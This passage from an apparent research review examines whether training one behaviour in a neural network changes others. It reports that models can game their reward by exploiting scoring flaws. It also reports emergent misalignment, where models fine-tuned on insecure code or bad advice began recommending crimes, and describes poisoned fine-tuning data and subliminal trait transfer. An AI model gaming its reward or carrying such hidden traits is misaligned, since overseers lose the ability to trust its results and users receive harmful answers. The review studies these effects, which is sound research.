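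This seems to contradict Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that the changes are nearly full rank. But rank counts every independent direction, however weak, so a matrix can have full rank even if one direction accounts for almost all of its effect. Rounding can also raise the rank. For example, this change has rank one, because its second row is half its first:

| | From input 1 | From input 2 |
|---|---|---|
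| To output 1 | 4 | 2 |
| To output 2 | 2 | 1 |

If the smallest entry rounds to zero, the second row becomes (2, 0). Neither row is then a multiple of the other, so the rank is two, the maximum for a matrix of this size. Some of the weak directions in real updates may arise this way.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of trained values much further. Its method, TinyLoRA, multiplies each trained value by a fixed random matrix, adds up the results and uses the model's existing weights to convert the total into an update. With 13 trained values (26 bytes), an 8-billion-parameter model reached 91% on school maths problems. Training by imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well.

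Each of the 13 trained numbers scales a whole matrix of changes, so adjusting just one can alter every weight in the matrices to which the method applies. An update specified by only a few numbers can therefore still be dense.

So little training may be enough because the model could already do most of the reasoning. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* notes that the rank-one result may mean reinforcement learning adds no new reasoning. If a small adjustment only makes the model use an existing ability more often, the size of that adjustment is weak evidence about how the network stores the ability. It is also weak evidence about networks that learn everything from reward, because they have no earlier abilities to draw on.

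### Why these counts leave coupling open

A training step changes nearly every weight in the 32-bit master copy, as Millidge's description suggests, but only about 1% of the weights in the rounded copy that the model uses. Among the long runs that Zhu and colleagues examined, even the one that changed the most left more than a third of the rounded weights unchanged. These figures don't measure how much rewarding one behaviour affects another, which depends largely on the overlap that the neural tangent kernel measures.

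A sparse update can have broad effects if it changes weights that many behaviours use. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights to which their model's answers were most sensitive, but leave open whether training only those weights would preserve its other abilities. A dense update can leave another behaviour unchanged, as in the six-weight policy.

The number and positions of the weights that training changes also depend on the coordinates used to describe the network. When Zhu and colleagues rewrote two layers of their model in different coordinates, the layers still computed the same functions, but training changed different weights. The rewrite could not have made those functions more or less separable. Testing for coupling therefore requires measuring how other behaviours change when training rewards one of them.

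## Whether training one behaviour changes others

Researchers measure coupling directly by training a model on one kind of task and then testing it on unrelated ones. A good experiment also trains a comparison model on similar data that lacks the feature under study, because any training changes a model somewhat. Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They show how widely a change can spread, but the effects of training with rewards may spread differently, because the model then learns from its own answers.

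### How one answer affects another

In 2024 Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland used the neural tangent kernel to analyse the fine-tuning of language models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives their formula for how training on answer y to prompt x changes the log-probabilities of the possible tokens after another prompt, x′:

Δ log π(·|x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

These are the same three factors as in *Janus-MOPD*. A comes from the softmax, K is the kernel, and G is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the logits.

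Ren and Sutherland also described the squeezing effect, a side effect of penalising an answer. A penalty changes the logits in the opposite direction to a reward, so the most likely alternative's logit rises the most. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, and the third receives a penalty with ηA equal to −1. Its probability falls to 0.01 and the first answer's rises to 0.81, but the second's also falls, to 0.18, even though it received no penalty. Penalising the first answer instead would have raised the probabilities of both others. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) likewise finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected answer is an "easy negative", a bad answer that the model already distinguishes from good ones.

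Squeezing happens even in a policy that is just a table of scores, but in a network it can also spread to other prompts through the kernel. Squeezing matters for training by reward because methods such as GRPO constantly penalise wrong answers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and defines a score for each token's influence, which can be used to identify harmful tokens before the update.

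### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of broad spillover is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. A comparison model trained on the same code, presented as material for a security course, mostly remained aligned. Learning to write insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the wider change, which also depended on what the examples implied about the intentions behind the code.

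Other narrow datasets have similar effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Nadaf used a better comparison group in a test of a 14-billion-parameter model. After training on bad examples from four subjects, the model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% after training on the same amount of harmless data from the same number of subjects.

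However, the size of the effect depends heavily on details of the data. When Nadaf repeated the original comparison, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Betley and colleagues had found more misalignment from the insecure code. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice. On average, training on the code versions produced about half as much misalignment as training on the same content written as advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) investigated why a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately. Most of this recovery came from a difference in the length of the example answers.

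The experiments closest to Millidge's question involve reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls it "highly generalizable". Li and colleagues list reinforcement learning with reward hacking among the kinds of training known to cause emergent misalignment, which is therefore not confined to training by imitation.

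Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, studied how the surrounding data affects this kind of spillover. They used supervised fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking, each with a prompt stating that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. Training on these examples alone left the rate of misaligned answers at about 7%, the same as before. When they added clean examples with an ordinary prompt, so that reward hacking made up 20% of the data, the rate under the grading-script prompt rose to 16%. The rate under the ordinary prompt did not change.

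Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. If the bad behaviour, the task and the special prompt always occur together, training tends to link the behaviour to the task. If the data also includes clean examples of the same task, only the special prompt predicts the behaviour, so training links the behaviour to the prompt. The same examples of bad behaviour can therefore affect other behaviours or leave them alone, depending on what else is in the data. Measuring spillover from one dataset does not reveal a fixed degree of coupling in the network.

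### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can spread from a "teacher" model to a "student" model through data that never mentions the trait. They called this subliminal learning, and found it when the two models shared a starting point. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removes anything that is not a number or a separator. The student trains on the remaining sequences without the cat prompt, and afterwards sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

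A short calculation shows why a shared starting point might matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change d. Let J be the grid of sensitivities that records how each output on the number sequences responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

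Δθ = η JᵀJd

The inner product of this change with d is η‖Jd‖², which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, whatever the data is about. The trait may still not transfer, since the student may copy only the parts of d that affect numbers. The argument also doesn't apply directly to a teacher that gets its trait from a prompt, because the prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights.

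Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends strongly on how the student model is trained. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training with LoRA on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 20.8% of answers at LoRA rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

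The preference also disappeared when the prompt changed. One student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt but in only 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. In students trained with Qwen's usual prompt, the researchers recovered most of the preference for cats or eagles by applying the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen", and removed it by applying them everywhere except that word.

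Below rank 64, a single rank-one piece of each LoRA update was enough to produce most of the effect. The update therefore connects unrelated behaviours through a compact, context-dependent change instead of disturbing the whole network evenly. Ordinary training can apparently learn the number sequences without making this connection. When training with rewards, a link between two behaviours may therefore come partly from the training method, not only from the network's organisation.

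### What training by reward preserves

The most direct comparison of reward and imitation supports the view that the effects of training stay contained. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions or tool use, and copies of a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, some copies learned by imitation and others from a reward for success, using the same prompts. The researchers tried dozens of training settings and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. They then tested the language models on six unrelated sets of questions and the robot models on opening and closing drawers.

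The models trained by reward kept nearly all their earlier performance, while those trained by imitation lost a substantial amount. The gap was largest in maths, where even small gains from imitation came with a sharp decline on other tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the cause in a small network that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the network gives a probability of 0.6 to "4", 0.2 to "8" and 0.2 to "9". Training that rewards even answers can remove the "9" and rescale the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. Training by imitation might instead teach the network to answer "0" for every even digit, which is a much larger change for the same accuracy.

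Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the network's old and new probabilities on the digit task. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and a similar curve explained 71% in the language models. In the small network, three measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

Further experiments showed that the advantage came from learning from the model's own answers. Training on these answers that rewarded correct ones but never penalised wrong ones caused as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that penalised wrong answers but used examples the model hadn't produced caused about as much forgetting as imitation. In the small network, imitation could cause less forgetting than reward training if the researchers chose whichever correct labels required the smallest change in probabilities.

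These results suggest that a reward for one task usually does little damage to unrelated skills. They don't show that the skills are separate inside the network, since a small enough change can leave other skills intact even in a tightly coupled network. The close link between KL divergence and forgetting is a sign of coupling, because larger changes on one task went with greater losses on others. Reward training can also cause substantial forgetting, as when Ding and colleagues' language model lost almost nine points in maths while learning later subjects. Skill tests may miss changes in conduct, such as a greater tendency to deceive.

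### When a lost behaviour is still there

Performance can drop after training even when the circuit responsible is undamaged. Jain et al. (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?*, found that a capability seemingly removed by fine-tuning could return within a few steps of further training. They concluded that fine-tuning can add a "wrapper" around existing capabilities, and that training on a superficially unrelated task can remove a wrapper that had kept a model safe. In this case, training one behaviour changes another even though the underlying capability survives.

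*Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs* (Wang, 2025) reports a similar pattern in models that had become less safe after training in reasoning. Removing neurons associated with reasoning greatly reduced the models' harmful answers, while removing random neurons had no effect. Wang concludes that the later training had masked the safety mechanisms without erasing them. Other behaviours may interfere with each other because they use the same neurons. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) found that safety and helpfulness shared many key neurons but needed different patterns of activity in them. Forcing these neurons into the pattern for one behaviour made the models worse at the other. Reasoning relied on different neurons.

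The newest neuron-level evidence comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The fine-tuned models included examples of emergent misalignment, subliminal learning and backdoors, in which a trigger produces a hidden behaviour. Shone and Dunlap concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in earlier training. This makes the change easier to interpret, especially because *Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

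Fine-tuning has less to build when it reuses existing parts of the network, but it doesn't necessarily have fewer side effects. Those depend on how many other behaviours already use the neurons it strengthens.

### Everything entangled, or one part turned up?

Emergent misalignment has two possible explanations. The network may be so entangled that changing one behaviour disturbs almost every other, as the one-big-circuit hypothesis predicts. Or many behaviours may depend on a shared part, such as a direction that represents what kind of character is speaking, and narrow training may strengthen that part. If the second explanation is right, researchers should be able to prevent or reduce the misalignment by removing the part, and cause it by adding the part to a model that hasn't had the narrow training.

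Nadaf found evidence for both. The spillover formula predicts that an update will affect another behaviour if the two gradients overlap. To test this, Nadaf measured the cosine similarity between the first training step and the gradient that would make misaligned answers to unrelated questions more likely than aligned ones. For insecure code, the similarity was 0.0192, thousands of times greater than for a random direction. But for ordinary harmless conversation it was higher, at 0.0233. Training on insecure code pushed towards misalignment only about 7% more strongly than training on the educational version of the same code.

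This suggests a broad drift that has little to do with misalignment. Training on the harmless mixture of four subjects raised the log-probabilities of misaligned answers by 115.2, almost as much as the 128.2 from training on the bad mixture. Aligned answers also became more likely, and the model trained on the harmless mixture gave almost no misaligned answers in practice. Entanglement can therefore shift many probabilities without causing misaligned behaviour.

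To look for a shared part, Nadaf had the original model read the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Nadaf used the differences in the model's activity to find a small subspace for each of four subjects. These subspaces overlapped far more than chance would predict. Nadaf then fine-tuned a model on bad examples while removing the subspace from its activity. None of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised its misalignment from zero to as much as 45.4%.

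Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared attention heads in three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one fine-tuned on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy, they found the direction separating misaligned answers from aligned ones, then ranked 368 heads by how much each moved the original model's activity in that direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies. The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the same heads' output in the original model.

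The table compares these interventions with random controls. The questions and scoring rules differ between rows, so the rates are comparable only within a row.

| Intervention | Misaligned before | Misaligned after | After random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf: remove subspace during training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Haseeb and Tahir: restore five heads, medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Haseeb and Tahir: restore five heads, finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
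| Haseeb and Tahir: restore five heads, sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random controls are strong evidence against the idea that every part contributes about equally. Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads between copies. On average, the transplants restored 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on the preference for misaligned answers, so the heads are partly interchangeable between copies. However, the main test used only nine questions. A head's output also reflects changes in earlier layers, so these heads may pass on misalignment that training stored elsewhere.

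Neither study found a part whose removal stopped only the spillover. When Nadaf removed the subspace during training, the model also stopped learning the narrow bad behaviour, whose score fell from 0.902 to zero. That score used the same alignment scale as the main result, so one cannot tell from it whether the intervention removed a misalignment mechanism or the ability to play a bad character. Removing the subspace after training eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. A double dissociation would require one intervention that stops the broad misalignment but leaves the narrow behaviour intact, and another that does the reverse.

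Other attempts to reverse the effect with a single direction have also only partly worked. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, pushing the model trained on financial advice towards honesty reduced misaligned answers from 40.7% to 20.8% at best. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) used a similar method to reduce a misalignment score from 70.7 to 50.4, while further training on harmless data reduced it to 40.8.

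Differences between datasets are also hard to explain with a single general misalignment direction. Li and colleagues extracted misalignment directions from models trained on different kinds of data. In one 32-billion-parameter model, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction increased it to 15.28%. The similar directions that other researchers found may therefore reflect the common format of advice datasets. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates often differed greatly in which behaviours they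 showed, which would be surprising if training only raised or lowered a single general tendency towards misalignment.

The spillover also varies widely between questions. Li and colleagues used the original model's activity to measure how far each of 822 questions lay from the fine-tuning data. The further away a question was, the less misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The original models showed almost no such pattern. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activity before fine-tuning could predict which questions would be affected. This pattern fits the weaker version of shard theory, in which motives depend on context but share weights. It also fits a single coupled network whose kernel links similar situations more strongly than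 different ones.

The evidence therefore favours several shared parts, each affecting some contexts more than others, over a uniformly entangled network or a single misalignment switch. The concentration of effects in these parts may be partly a product of LoRA, which Nadaf and Haseeb and Tahir also used, because subliminal learning disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained without LoRA.

All the experiments that separate the two explanations also used supervised fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which might keep the spillover smaller, as it did for forgetting. But a reward-hacking policy produces its own bad examples, and rewarding them makes similar ones more likely in the next round of training.

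## Whether neurons and attention heads divide by function

Fine-tuning experiments measure coupling from the outside, but researchers have also looked inside trained networks for parts with separate functions. Their results depend heavily on whether they treat single weights, neurons, attention heads or whole layers as the parts.

### Shared features and specialised branches

The early evidence came from the image classifier InceptionV1, whose shared features Millidge had interpreted as a sign of one big circuit. Olah and colleagues report that detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes all draw on the network's curve detectors, and that neurons that recognise dog heads combine detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues.

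The same network also keeps some functions apart. Over three layers, it processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them in neurons that respond to both. This surprised Olah and colleagues, since a network could recognise dogs from eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. The network does not keep cars separate in the same way. A middle layer has a separate neuron for cars, which responds to windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Damage to those neurons would affect the detection of both cars and dogs.

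Most layers of InceptionV1 have four branches, which work in parallel and cannot exchange information until their outputs rejoin. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found that training tends to sort related features into the same branch. In one layer, all 30 curve-related features were in a branch with only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. The probability of this happening by chance is less than 1 in 10²⁰. Voss and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop causes the sorting, in which the first half of a branch learns features that are useful to the second half, and the second half learns to build on them. The curve branch also has larger filters than the others, which might suit curves, although the corresponding branch in the previous layer has filters of the same size and specialises in colour.

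Branches may only reveal a division that training produces anyway. The first layers of InceptionV1 have no branches, yet the connections between them mainly separated colour features from black-and-white ones. Even so, a specialised branch is not a separate circuit for one behaviour. Many kinds of object have curved edges, so removing the curve branch would probably make the network worse at recognising most of them.

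### Cutting the wiring into groups

In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, and colleagues looked for modules without deciding in advance what the modules should do. They treated a network as a graph in which the neurons are points and the size of each weight, ignoring its sign, is the strength of a link. An algorithm then divided the graph into four groups, aiming for strong links within groups and weak links between them. The score for a division is

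n-cut = sum over groups of (link strength leaving the group ÷ total link strength of its neurons)

With four groups, this score is 0 if no link crosses between groups and 4 if every link does. A network might score low just because it has few connections, or a few very strong ones. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with 320 shuffled copies, which had the same weights in each layer but in random positions.

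The networks were small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Pruning gradually set 90% of their weights to zero during the second half of training. Each of the ten networks trained on pictures of clothing was more modular than all 320 of its shuffled copies, which places it above about 99.7% of random networks with the same weights. Seven of the ten trained on handwritten digits were also more modular than all their shuffled copies. On CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, only one network was, and five were less modular than all their shuffled copies.

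Even the clearest of these modules were weak. In the clothing networks, about 47% of an average group's link strength led outside the group (an average n-cut of 1.88), compared with 50% in their shuffled copies (1.99). Filan and colleagues describe the networks as "still rather monolithic". Networks that memorised random labels were clearly modular after pruning, but before it they were no more modular than untrained networks, so networks that keep all their weights may look less modular by this measure.

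Filan and colleagues later replaced the paper with two others, one on how well networks divide into clusters and one on whether parts of a network specialise. Specialisation needs a separate test, because a group of well-connected neurons may not have a distinct function.

### Finding the weights a function needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from a network's functions instead of its wiring. They froze a trained network and gave every weight a switch that either kept it or set it to zero. They then trained this set of switches, called a mask, on one function, with a penalty for each weight kept, so that only the weights needed for that function remained. Inverting the mask removes those weights and keeps the rest, which shows what the network can do without them.

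In one experiment, networks learned to add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks that selected the weights for each operation shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle. With only its addition weights left, a simple feedforward network tended to add even when the task was to multiply. A recurrent network tended to produce invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined.

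The second experiment tested whether networks reuse weights when they have to do the same thing twice. Each network received two pairs of numbers and had to add each pair, with separate inputs and outputs for the two pairs. The networks could have used the same weights for both pairs, but they learned addition twice, in almost entirely different weights. Removing the first pair's weights from a recurrent network reduced its accuracy on that pair from 100% to 2% and left accuracy on the second pair at 100%. Removing the second pair's weights reduced accuracy on that pair to 2% and left accuracy on the first at 99%.

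This nearly perfect double dissociation between two copies of one function is evidence against one big circuit, but also against the idea that training builds one part for each recurring subproblem and reuses it. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depended more on whether tasks had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same computation. They suggest that ordinary networks have difficulty routing information from different places into a single module, because the weights that route information also transform it.

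The same pattern appeared in networks that translated commands such as "jump twice" into moves. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on data in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs appeared in longer commands that followed the same rules. The mask removed weights that the full network needed for longer commands containing "jump". The network had apparently stored some combinations separately instead of applying a general rule. Image classifiers also had weights that mattered for only one class. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, a network often misclassified aeroplanes as birds or ships, probably because all three often appear against blue backgrounds.

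Choosing which weights to delete is itself a form of training, so a mask may find a subnetwork that can do a task but is not the one the full network relies on. Inverting the masks to remove the chosen weights destroyed the function, which is some evidence that the full network does rely on them. Csordás and colleagues also caution that the separation between addition and multiplication might not be enough to stop further training on one from damaging the other.

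### One circuit does not make a module

The induction circuit, part of Millidge's evidence for separate circuits in transformers, needs only two kinds of attention head. If "green lamp" appeared earlier in a text and "green" has just appeared again, the circuit predicts "lamp". A head in an early layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. An induction head in a later layer then attends to the token marked "green", which is "lamp", and copies it to the output.

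Induction heads also belong to the circuit for names in GPT-2 small, where they help detect that a name has occurred before. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) examined how far such reuse goes in the larger GPT-2 Medium by comparing the names task with questions about coloured objects. A typical question lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 heads important for at least one task, 25 (78%) were important for both.

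The two circuits follow largely the same steps, except that the colour circuit steers the copying heads towards the right object instead of away from a repeated name. The model answered 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do in the names task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This suggests that the heads form a general mechanism for choosing between options in a text. However, a circuit that other researchers had found for comparing numbers in GPT-2 small had almost nothing in common with the one for names.

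The usual tests of whether a circuit is sufficient and necessary for a task would not have revealed this sharing, because they count a part as necessary even if the model needs it for every other task too. To detect such parts, researchers have to ablate the circuit and test the model on other tasks.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) did this for six tasks, including addition, logic, the names task and science questions, in five language models. They first built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP layers. The overlap between circuits for different tasks averaged 0.56, measured as the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number in either one. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more harm than ablating a random set of parts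 of the same size and type, so these circuits were important but not specific to their tasks.

In one model, 14 of the 17 parts that all six circuits shared were entire MLP layers, so the figure of 0.56 does not mean that tasks share half their attention heads. Each MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and ablating a whole layer could damage many tasks even if every task had its own neurons. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons instead, the circuits for different tasks overlapped very little, and ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's circuit.

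However, these neuron circuits varied from one example to the next, so they were not stable modules. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% when circuits were made of heads and MLP layers. The method used to find circuits also matters. For the same tasks, a second method's circuits overlapped with the first's by only 0.23, less than the overlap between different tasks under the first method. A low overlap between two published circuits may therefore reflect different methods rather than different functions.

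### The same heads doing different work

A list of heads can also make two tasks look more separate than they are. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examined the heads that make language models reuse material from the prompt. Searches based on different relations between words returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly contained a common core that worked across relations. The type of relation mainly adjusted the effect of this core.

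Conversely, two tasks can use the same heads in different ways. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models three facts about whether points A, B and C were connected, and changed only the question. One question was whether there was a path from A to C through B, and another was whether A led directly to C. They slightly changed the output of an early head and measured the effect on later parts of the model. In one model, switching from the first question to the second more than doubled that head's influence on one later head and reduced its influence further downstream by about a fifth.

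Mohapatra and Bassett then left the written question unchanged and edited the model's activity to make it answer a different one. The same heads began to respond to a different fact and to affect later heads differently. To measure the change, they used small changes in activity to derive two rules for predicting how one head would respond to another, one with the edit and one without it. Using the rule that matched the condition, instead of the average of the two, reduced the prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma-2-9B but only 5.0% in Qwen3-14B.

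Two functions can therefore share every head and still be partly separable, if each uses different directions in the heads' output or runs only in certain contexts. Removing whole heads would not reveal this separation, much as removing neurons did not reveal it in Saha and colleagues' tanh networks. It is unclear how far the findings extend to other tasks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that earlier studies prove that models can reuse circuits, but warns against assuming that they do or do not reuse them in a new setting.

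### Which functions have their own neurons

The strongest evidence for modules in large language models comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). The study tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (maths, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. These domains correspond to separate networks in the human brain.

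For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by multiplying how much its activity differed between the two problems by how sensitive the answer was to that activity. Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their most important neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

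Han and colleagues then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task. While the model performed another task, they replaced these neurons' activity with their activity on the alternative version of the problem. The table gives the average loss of accuracy.

| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
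| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is a double dissociation between each pair of domains, which is hard to reconcile with a network in which every part matters equally for everything. Vocabulary alone does not seem to explain it. GPT-2 can represent what the words mean but performed no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, and it separated language from everything else but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

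The method is better at finding differences than shared components, though, so it could miss neurons that every task needs. A neuron that does the same essential work for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, for example, has the same activity in both, so its score is zero.

Other ways of dividing up a model's abilities find no such neurons. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, looked for neurons that were much more active in one domain than in others. In three smaller models, about 1% of neurons had more than 60% of their activity in just one of four domains: English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. When the researchers switched off the 2% of neurons most selective for Chinese in one model, its prediction error on Chinese rose by 8.58, while its error on English rose by 0.013. (Both figures are relative to switching off the same number of random neurons.)

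None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models passed the 60% threshold for academic subjects, such as biomedicine and the humanities. Switching off the most selective neurons for a subject still reduced performance on that subject more than on others, but never by more than 2.4 times as much on average. A simple classifier could nevertheless identify the subject from the models' activity with over 85% accuracy, even though no separate group of neurons was responsible for that information.

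Armstrong and colleagues argue that neurons specialise only where the training data itself falls into distinct parts. Chinese text and computer code share few tokens, so training on them changes different weights, whereas biology and physics texts use much of the same language. This fits their results, but they did not test it by training models on different data. Han and colleagues found partly separate neurons for three kinds of reasoning, even though all three are largely in English. The two studies also selected neurons differently, one by activity and the other by effect on the answer, and a neuron can be active without affecting the answer.

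The labels can also be misleading. Switching off the neurons selective for code reduced accuracy on maths problems written in English by 16 to 24 percentage points. A developer who removed them to stop a model from writing code would also make it worse at maths.

### What noise does to the wiring

A different kind of training might separate functions that ordinary training leaves partly mixed. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained a small network with four inputs and four outputs, where each output depended on only one input. The task divides perfectly into four parts, but ordinary training produced a network that mixed the inputs in its early layers and separated them later. The network could still give correct answers because the effects of irrelevant inputs cancelled out.

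The researchers then added random noise to each neuron's activity during training. Noise of a constant size had little effect, but when more active neurons received more noise, the connections divided into four separate groups, one for each input.

The reason lies in how noise increases the error. If a neuron has activity h and a weight W to the next layer, the noise adds an average squared error of

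σ² W² |h|^α

where σ sets the overall level of noise and α determines how it grows with activity. With constant noise, α is 0 and the activity drops out, which leaves ordinary weight decay. Mixing two signals across two neurons need not increase the sum of the squared weights, so weight decay gives training no reason to keep the signals apart.

When α is 1, mixing signals can increase the error caused by noise. Suppose a network has to pass on two signals, but only the first is present, with strength 1. If each signal has its own neuron, the activities are 1 and 0. If the network rotates the signals by 45 degrees, both neurons have an activity of about 0.71. The squares of each neuron's outgoing weights add up to 1 in both cases, so the noise adds σ² to the error when the signals are separate and 1.41σ² when they are mixed. If both signals are present at equal strength, mixing adds less error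 than separation. In this simple network, separation therefore reduces the error only when the signals seldom occur together. Networks with suitable nonlinear neurons, such as the four-input network, do not need this condition.

Qian and colleagues obtained the same effect without noise by adding a similar penalty on weights and activity to the training score. Dropout, which silences random neurons during training, also produced modular connections, since it disturbs active neurons more than quiet ones. Filan and colleagues had earlier found that dropout made their networks much more modular. Nine of their ten CIFAR-10 networks trained with dropout were more modular than all their shuffled copies, compared with one of ten trained without it. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, stronger noise made the connections more modular but the answers less accurate, and the amount of data needed for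 modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task.

Networks trained with the penalty were more robust to noise once they had enough data. Qian and colleagues also report that modular networks generalised better, but they showed this in networks built with separate pathways from the start. These networks learned a function of two inputs from half of its range and usually predicted the other half correctly, while fully connected ones did not. The experiment supports building modules in, but does not show that adding noise to ordinary training would bring the same benefit.

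For networks trained without such noise or penalties, these results agree with Clune and colleagues' finding that a task with separable parts is not enough to produce separable wiring. However, this evidence comes from tiny networks. The large language models in Han and colleagues' study developed specialised neurons even though their training score did not penalise active neurons. These findings are compatible because neurons can specialise while remaining densely connected to neurons that have other functions.

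## How many neurons one prediction uses

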